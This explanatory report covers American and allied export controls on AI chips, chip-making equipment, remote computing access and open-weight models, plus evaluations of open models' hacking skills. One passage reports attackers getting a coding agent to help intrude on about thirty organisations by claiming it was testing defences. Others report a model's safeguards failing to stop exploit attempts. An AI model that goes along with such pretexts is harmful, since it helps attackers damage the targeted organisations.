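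### Flynn's case for controlling equipment

A month after the geospatial rule, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020). Flynn argued that the government should control exports of the machines that make advanced chips, but not exports of general-purpose AI software.

Flynn compared general AI software to a machine shop, which can make many specialised tools. American companies gave away general AI software libraries because wide use brought them free contributions from outside programmers and recruits who already knew the tools. Controlling the libraries would have set the government against the companies it relied on to enforce the controls. But sellers of specialised AI products made money from each copy and already tried to prevent piracy. Flynn thought that existing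 rules on military and surveillance items, together with controls on end uses and end users, covered those products well enough.

Chip-making equipment looked far easier to control. By Flynn's figures, American firms made 47% of it, Japanese firms 30% and Dutch firms 17%. One company made the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It made a few dozen a year and sold them for $116 million each. Regulators could identify the sellers and count the machines, and a buyer could not easily copy or smuggle one.

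Flynn opposed broad controls on AI chips at that stage. After export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, TaihuLight, its builders used Chinese-designed chips, and it became the fastest computer in the world. On this view, restricting chips before restricting the equipment to make them would encourage China to build its own chip industry.

Other assessments disagree about hardware controls. According to the law firm MassPoint, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, also recommended controls on AI hardware, especially chip-making equipment. Cremean doubts that hardware controls bring more than limited benefits, even when run efficiently, and thinks they could backfire by speeding up foreign development. Bown's concern that American controls need other suppliers to hold back comparable goods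 applies to equipment as much as to software. According to Flynn's market shares, more than half of the equipment came from outside the United States.

Flynn's argument about software rested on a distinction that has since weakened. In 2020 it was reasonable to treat general AI software as free and untrained, and trained systems as able to do one narrow job each. Flynn mentions a non-profit that withheld a trained model in 2019 for fear of misuse, but only as evidence that researchers resent limits on sharing. Today's large language models are both trained and general. A developer that keeps the weights private and charges for access has the same reason to prevent copying as Flynn's sellers of specialised software. Flynn's reasoning about incentives therefore implies that a government can plausibly control a closed general model but not an open-weight one.

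### Wassenaar after 2022

Wassenaar changes its control lists only by consensus, and both Russia and Ukraine are members. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, most other members restricted their exports to Russia, though they still needed its agreement to add anything to the lists. Minor revisions continued, but proposals to control the newest technologies made little progress. The last year of the geospatial control fell in this period. However, Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, so there is no public record of who opposed what.

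Like-minded governments responded by writing the same controls into their own laws. During 2023 and 2024, Spain, France, Britain, Canada and others adopted national controls on quantum computers, which use quantum physics to tackle certain problems that ordinary computers handle badly. Several used almost identical wording, covering machines with at least 34 qubits (their basic units) and a very low error rate. The United States followed in September 2024 with controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology, and waived the licence for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent rules. In September 2025, the European Commission added items of this kind to the EU's common list without waiting for Wassenaar.

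This route avoids Russia's veto, and the American waiver gives other countries a commercial reason to join. But each government must pass, interpret and update its own version, and companies in countries that do not take part can keep selling, as Israeli spyware makers did. One advantage of the quantum controls over the spyware and geospatial entries is that a manufacturer can count its qubits and measure its error rate.

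## Chips, servers and rented computing power, 2019–2026

TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most advanced AI chips, and three other companies make nearly all the fast memory that goes beside them. A chip's maker can measure its speed, as with a quantum computer, and a buyer cannot copy the chip like a file. The United States did not need agreement within the Wassenaar Arrangement to control these chips, but it needed legal authority over factories outside its territory. The foreign direct product rule, an old part of its regulations, gave it that authority, and it first used the rule on a large scale against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

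### Huawei and the foreign direct product rule

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant nobody could supply it with items under the EAR without a licence. But TSMC could keep selling Huawei its most important chips. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, designed phone processors in China with American software, and TSMC made them in Taiwan, partly on American machines. The finished chips contained almost nothing American, so they fell far below the 25% de minimis threshold.

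The foreign direct product rule depends on how a manufacturer made an item, whatever the item contains. A foreign-made item comes under the EAR if it meets two tests:

- **Product:** the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is.
- **Destination:** the item is going to a specified country, or a specified organisation is a party to the sale.

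A seller in Taiwan then needs an American licence just as a seller in Texas would.

BIS rewrote the rule for Huawei twice in 2020. The May version covered chips that Huawei had designed, if a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) made them with specified American equipment. Huawei could still buy standard processors designed by other companies until August, when BIS dropped the condition that Huawei had designed the chip. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so Huawei could then buy nearly any advanced chip only from a supplier with an American licence.

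TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and roughly 35 million in 2021, though it had sold its budget brand, Honor, in between. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese foundry. The control had held for about three years. SMIC still relied on imported machines to make the processor, which supports Flynn's argument that equipment is the better place for a control.

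### Google's services and open-source Android

Huawei's phones ran Android. Google publishes Android's core operating system as open-source code but separately licenses proprietary apps and services, including the Play Store, Maps, Gmail and the background software that many other companies' apps use for notifications and payments.

The Entity List cut Huawei off from Google's services but not from Android's core code. The code was published, so it was outside the EAR, and Huawei could keep downloading it, changing it and installing it on new phones. Google's services required an agreement with Google and a continuing connection to its servers, and Google could not provide them for new Huawei models without a licence. A temporary licence let Google support existing phones until August 2020.

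Buyers in China hardly noticed the loss of Google's services, because phones there already came without them. Abroad, a new Huawei phone had a working operating system but could not officially run many of the apps that customers expected. Huawei built its own app store and services, and later its own operating system. The online and offline versions of the Lisbon contract reader differ in the same way as phones with and without Google's services.

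### The chip as a part

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone uses it. A foundry makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. A packaging company joins the die to stacks of memory. A manufacturer builds the packaged chips into servers, typically eight to a server. An operator installs the servers in a data centre and may rent them out by the hour.

| Stage | Who holds it | Main American control in December 2026 |
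|---|---|---|
| Logic die | Foundry, usually TSMC | Presumption that a large advanced die is a controlled AI chip |
| Memory stack | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Limit on memory speed for its size |
| Packaged chip | Designer, such as Nvidia | Limits on processing performance |
| Server | Server maker or reseller | The same limits, applied to any server containing such a chip |
| Data centre | Operator | Licence for serving certain customers on a large scale |
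| Rented hour | Customer | None on the rental itself |

Servers often fall under the encryption entries, which have looser rules. BIS added sub-entries, marked ".z", for products that belong to another entry but contain chips above the limits. A reseller therefore cannot treat a rack of AI chips as ordinary encryption equipment.

### How the performance limits work

The chip controls began in October 2022. BIS said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical to military advantage. The first version restricted chips based on both their computing speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but similar computing speed and were legal to sell in China.

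In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and adopted two other measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic die in square millimetres

A data-centre chip is in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The density test stops a designer from selling many small, efficient chips that each stay under the TPP limit but can be combined into a powerful machine.

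Two Nvidia chips with the same 814 mm² die show the effect:

- The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824 and its density is 19.4, so it is far above the upper limits.
- The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs about 148 trillion. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368 and its density is 2.9. It is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and just under the density limit that would apply at its TPP.

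Neither measure includes memory, which often limits speed more than arithmetic does when a trained model answers users. The H20's memory was slightly faster than the original H100's, so it was a good chip for running models, though much weaker than the H100 for training them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, although it was under the published limits. A few months later it agreed to grant licences.

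A January 2026 rule loosened the policy further. Under it, BIS considers sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in TPP and has faster memory, falls within these limits. The conditions include independent laboratory tests of every shipment before it leaves the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its remote users.

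*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the rule could permit up to a million chips. These would not be obsolete, since 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used chips of the H100 and H200 generation in December 2025, according to IFP.

### Controls on high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor to shorten the distance data travels. BIS's December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, controls stacks that move more than two gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area, a threshold that all HBM in production at the time exceeded.

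Two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, so the US control on it depends on the foreign direct product rule. The control applies to memory sold separately. Once a packager has joined the memory to a processor, the processor's classification determines whether the product needs a licence.

The same package of rules extended the foreign direct product rule to more chip-making equipment. It also created new control entries and expanded the Entity List, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own equipment controls, were exempt from the main equipment provision.

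### The foundry presumption

A foundry sees its customer's design but may not know who will use the finished chips. In October 2024, four years after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI chip, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC traced the design to orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, stopped supplying the company and told the American government. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. By one estimate, Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies.

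BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which presumes that any logic chip made with roughly 16-nanometre or more advanced technology is a data-centre AI chip above the upper limits. The foundry needs a licence to send the chip to a restricted destination unless it overcomes this presumption. It can do so if BIS has approved the designer, or if the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors and the foundry or an approved packager confirms the count. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the processor in a leading phone has about 20 billion.

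A foundry makes the die and can count the transistors itself, so unlike the governments in the Toshiba Machine case, it does not have to trust a description of the goods. The presumption also puts the burden of proof on the company with the best information. But it catches some harmless products, since a large laptop processor can exceed 30 billion transistors.

### How many chips reached China

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak speed in 8-bit calculations divided by the H100's.

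*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, contains the most careful public estimate of smuggling. It estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American controls through 2025. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000, which Epoch AI says is about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic supply of roughly 1.2 million, so the smuggled share of China's total could be anywhere from a fifth to more than half.

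Two other figures support the same conclusion, but they overlap with Epoch AI's estimate and cannot be added to it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Partner countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, as they did for Russia, but a sixfold gap is large. The Financial Times found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened its controls, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

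Legal sales were also large. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counted more than a million accelerators that companies had designed for the Chinese market to stay just within the limits. If BIS granted licences for all million chips in IFP's estimate, legal sales would supply more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025.

AI chips leaked far less than the parts costing about a dollar in Russian drones, which hardly any seller could track. Even so, a loss of this size shows that a high price and a small number of makers are not enough for a government to track chips after the first sale.

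### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could usually rent one abroad. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a foreign user could run software on a server as long as the user received no code, licence key or controlled technology. SemiAnalysis wrote that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had "unfettered access" to chips outside China through cloud companies.

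BIS's first approach to data centres was to approve trustworthy ones. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let approved operators in certain countries receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set licence terms for advanced chips worldwide, but in May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the rule.

That announcement raised doubts about purchases as well as rentals. One question, described in Quartz (2026), was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without the required licences. BIS said in guidance that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries had been in place since 2023. By the time BIS issued this guidance, Malaysia had about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction,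 by SemiAnalysis's count.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, controls the chips that make renting possible, but still does not define renting as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of the countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

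"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s, or 95 servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator must add up the capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to work as one. TPP measures speed, so the rule limits how much capacity the customers can use at once, and a cluster just under the limit can run all year.

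If an operator takes delivery of chips for Malaysian customers and signs a large Chinese customer a year later, the rule treats this as an in-country transfer that requires a licence, even if nobody moves the chips. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

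The control has no de minimis threshold, so American chips stay under it when a foreign company builds them into its own servers. Morrison Foerster compares this to the State Department's see-through rule. Unlike that rule, the control applies only when someone knows of a forbidden use.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. The rule follows reported chip deals worth $12 billion between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Some of those chips may have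 gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show a customer, are exempt from the data-centre control because BIS says they do not pose the same threat. But the chips that train a recommender can also train a language model, and ByteDance trains both. The operator must therefore find out what its customer is training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only where customers were not trying to hide it. That result does not show that classifiers can tell recommender training from language-model training, since both are AI training.

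The rule also narrows the ways that foundries can overcome the presumption for designers in restricted countries. It formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips keeps its worldwide reach. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation.

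A large data-centre operator is in many ways a better control point than a chip reseller. It is easy to identify, it has a contract with the customer, and it can switch off access at any time. But it must also establish who ultimately owns the customer and, for the exemption, what the customer is computing, which is harder. It also loses revenue if it finds a problem. The rule is too new for there to be any evidence about how operators behave. Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access itself under the export-control statute.

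### Location checks and usage limits

Some researchers and legislators want to get the information that sellers lack from the chip itself. The simplest proposal is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The holder of a smuggled chip can delay its reply, which makes the chip appear farther away, but cannot make it appear closer.

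The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department six months to require location checks on advanced chips before export. Such proposals have made China suspicious of American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-verification software that customers could choose to install.

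A location check would help with smuggling but would do nothing about a chip that sits lawfully in Malaysia while a Chinese company rents it. Usage limits are meant to cover that case as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design in which each chip contains thousands of small security blocks with an allowance that runs down as the chip calculates. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its holder obtains a new licence. Ten thousand blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each would take up about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. A government could then reverse a sale by not renewing the licence.

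Nobody has shown a working prototype. Existing chips count their own operations for debugging, but a determined owner could tamper with the counters through the chip's firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore reach that point between late 2031 and 2034, and it would not cover chips already sold.

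Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure on each AI chip. They also propose outside observers in the factories, a registry of chips and data centres, and detailed tests on perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of testing at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. That is useful against a large secret cluster, but Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model may take only one compromised device, which would have a one in a thousand chance of being tested.

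### Substitution, efficiency and the cost to allies

Critics say the controls push China to make its own chips, as Flynn warned in 2020, and Huawei's Ascend line and SMIC's progress support this. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks HBM, and that with only Chinese-made HBM its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. It also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. These estimates are the best evidence that the memory control is working. However, Nvidia supplies the whole world, so an amount equal to a small share of its output could still be enough for a few large Chinese training runs. The forecast also counts HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained by smuggling, and the size of that supply is uncertain.

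Better training methods could also weaken a limit on hardware. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. That cluster had a TPP of about 32 million, more than two and a half times the November 2026 limit. At the limit, 758 chips could in principle do the same work in five months instead of eight weeks, and each gain in efficiency shortens that delay. Supporters of the controls reply that companies with more chips can use the same methods, so the gap between the leaders and the rest remains. Developers also need many chips for experiments and for serving users, which the chip-hours for a single training run don't include.

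Allies and the chip industry objected most strongly to the AI Diffusion Rule. SIA (2025), the industry's American trade association, complained that the government had written the rule without formal consultation and called it "poorly calibrated". SIA's members lose sales when controls tighten, but independent analysts were worried too. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the rule would hurt countries such as Malaysia and India that had planned their AI industries around imported chips, and would probably lead to a rival set of AI technologies centred on China.

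The November 2026 rule partly addresses this objection by adding five countries instead of most of the world. In those five, however, the exemption for American companies puts local competitors at a disadvantage. An American cloud company in Johor can receive advanced chips if its supplier files reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. As long as Huawei cannot make enough chips for China, Malaysian operators have fewer ways to replace American parts than European satellite makers had, but their incentive to switch will grow if Huawei's output does.

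## How frontier AI capability came to be built into other products, 2023–2026

Chip controls affect who can train and run large models, but most people use AI through products that other companies make. In early 2023, developers began supplying models for those products in two ways, through APIs and as downloadable weights. On 1 March OpenAI let software companies call the model behind ChatGPT through an API. Meta had just announced LLaMA, whose weights it sent only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them online. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

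*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key open-weight releases since then. Meta and the French company Mistral made most of the early ones. Chinese companies made every release on the list from January 2025 to August 2026 except OpenAI's gpt-oss, so an American regulator who wants to contact an open-weight developer may well have to contact a company in China.

### What each party to a hosted model can see

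A request to a hosted model can pass through several companies. For example, a lawyer might use a contract reader from a Lisbon firm, which adds its own instructions to the text. The firm then sends both either to the model's developer or to a cloud company that runs the model on its own servers. If the request goes through a cloud company, the developer may not see the text or know who the customer is, depending on its contract with that company.

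| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see | Can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer selling directly | The integrator's account, the requests and their volume | The integrator's customers | The integrator |
| Cloud reseller | The integrator's billing details and volume, and the text if its contract allows | The integrator's customers | The integrator |
| Integrator | The customer's name, payments and use of the product | What the customer does with the answers | One customer |
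| End user | The product | Often, which model answers | Nothing |

Developers can sometimes catch serious misuse from the activity they see. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and attributed the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators got the model to cooperate by claiming it was testing defences, and used it for an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. If the group had worked through an integrator with thousands of customers, its requests would have reached Anthropic under one account, mixed with those of the other customers.

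Routing services add another company to the chain. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* describes keeping Anthropic's coding tool and all its settings while changing only the model behind it. The routing service OpenRouter sent the tool's requests to Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The tool felt slow at first, but it worked. A product can therefore remain usable after losing access to a model, if another can replace it.

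### Open weights and their descendants

An open-weight release lets anyone download and run the trained model. Lambert reserves "open source" for the few releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla, which favours open models, examined sixteen notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open source asks for. An integrator who downloads one of these models cannot check what it was trained on, including whether its developer used outputs from another company's model.

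Most public models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. An uploader can declare which model a new one is based on, and whether it was made by fine-tuning, quantizing, merging several models or adding a small set of extra weights. By April 2025, Alibaba counted more than 100,000 models there that others had derived from its Qwen family. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the site's records to draw family trees among 1.86 million models. Derived models tended to have more permissive licences than their parents, often in breach of the parents' terms. Their documentation was shorter, and more of it came from templates.

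These trees contain only what uploaders chose to declare. A blank entry can mean an original model or an undeclared copy, and a company that fine-tunes a model for its own product has no reason to upload the result. Investigators with both models' weights can check for copying by comparing them, since light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to the parent's. This doesn't work for a distilled model, which shares no weights with its source.

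Downloading the largest models is easier than running them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 18 chips to hold the weights, and running the model requires more memory. Many users therefore rent an open model from a hosting company. Much like a closed developer, a host can see its customers and close their accounts, but anyone it turns away can go to a competitor with the same weights.

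Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer hold anything back. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to do safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Distillation and small models

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) and choosing among them. In the original form of distillation, the smaller model (the student) learns to match all of the larger model's probabilities, which requires access to the larger model itself. Someone who only has an API account usually gets text. The student's developer then trains it on the answers, adjusting its weights to reduce

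loss = −average of log P(larger model's answer | prompt)

where P is the probability that the student gives to that answer. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the larger model wrote. For a reasoning model the answer can include the intermediate steps, which teach the student a method as well as a result.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a test of how well a large model's skill transfers to smaller ones. The test was unusually clear because DeepSeek owned the large model and reported the smaller models' scores. It fine-tuned six small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its R1 model. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, and a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters, about 5% of R1's size, scored 72.6%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it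 scored only 47.0%. Fine-tuning had transferred most of R1's skill at these problems, at far less cost than developing it from scratch.

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, retained much less of R1's capability. It scored 28.9% on the same competition. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam on which guessing earns 25%, it scored 33.8%, against 71.5% for R1.

Broader evidence supports the same conclusion, though it doesn't isolate the effect of distillation from other improvements. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Phones can run even smaller models offline, and suppliers cannot monitor or switch off a model used this way. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without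 a signal.

### How far open models trail

The gap between open and closed models is usually measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index to when the open model's weights were released. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

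On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case open models trail the best models in existence by more than this.

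Estimates of how quickly open models catch up with closed ones depend on the tests used. Raschka's index gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B a lag of 71 days. OpenAI released GPT-4o exactly 71 days before Llama's release, on 13 May 2024, so on this index Meta's model caught up with GPT-4o in about ten weeks. SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

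Epoch AI estimated that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own general index, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of task that models can complete. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so this lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can.

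The largest published estimate of how far open models lag comes from tests that developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones, across 17 benchmarks in total. Developers can tune a model towards a public test, deliberately or not, and these figures suggest that open developers gain more from this tuning. A lag of three or four months on a public index is therefore probably an underestimate.

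### Cyber skills and the Kimi K3 assessment

Governments have tested the gap between open and closed models most carefully for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for open models from most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ten runs at a longer simulated attack. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the long attack. AISI treats the delay as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, before attackers get similar skills without safeguards.

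On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the two-part *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a week earlier but had not yet posted its weights.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20.

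The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per run, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten runs, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven of ten.

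One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is better evidence than the single completion. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a path to the end. A real company with competent security staff would be harder to attack.

The scores also measure what the models can do, which differs from what an attacker can get from them. The testers switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The practical gap for an attacker may therefore be much smaller than 17 steps against 28.5.

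The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed so far on exploits. This is consistent with how distillation works, because a student model cannot learn from answers that the larger model's supplier refuses to give. But less training on security tasks would produce the same pattern, and the newsletter Interconnects attributes Kimi K3's general strength to Moonshot's success in scaling up known methods and data.

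By October the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, which scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171. Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, although some of the scores come from only a few tests. Open models can do damage even with this lag, as Epoch AI showed later that month when it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working one-click exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

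### The falling price of a given capability

Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a particular benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score over time on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

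The price of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. They warn against reading the figures as exact. Benchmarks leave out the retries and human checking that real work needs, and companies that sell at a loss also make the technology look cheaper than it is.

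Open models add to the pressure on prices. In AISI's tests, a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made the least progress.

Falling prices make a component's share of a product's price an even worse guide to its importance. Suppose the Lisbon firm pays €400 a year per customer for a fixed level of capability. At the average rate of decline, the same capability costs about €31 after one year and €2.40 after two. In a €10,000 product, the model's share drops from 4% to 0.02% over those two years, though its capability has not changed.

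### Why training compute is a weaker guide

Regulators who wanted a number to measure, as they had with chips, settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. These thresholds are based on scaling laws. Researchers trained models of many sizes and found that prediction errors fall at a steady rate as developers add computing power and data, so the size of a training run gave a rough forecast of what the model could do. The thresholds also limited regulation to a handful of rich companies.

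Distillation weakens the forecast because the student model benefits from the computing used to train another model. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and another company uses 2 × 10²⁴ to train a student on the large model's answers. The student falls well below both thresholds, even if it nearly matches the large model on the tasks it copied.

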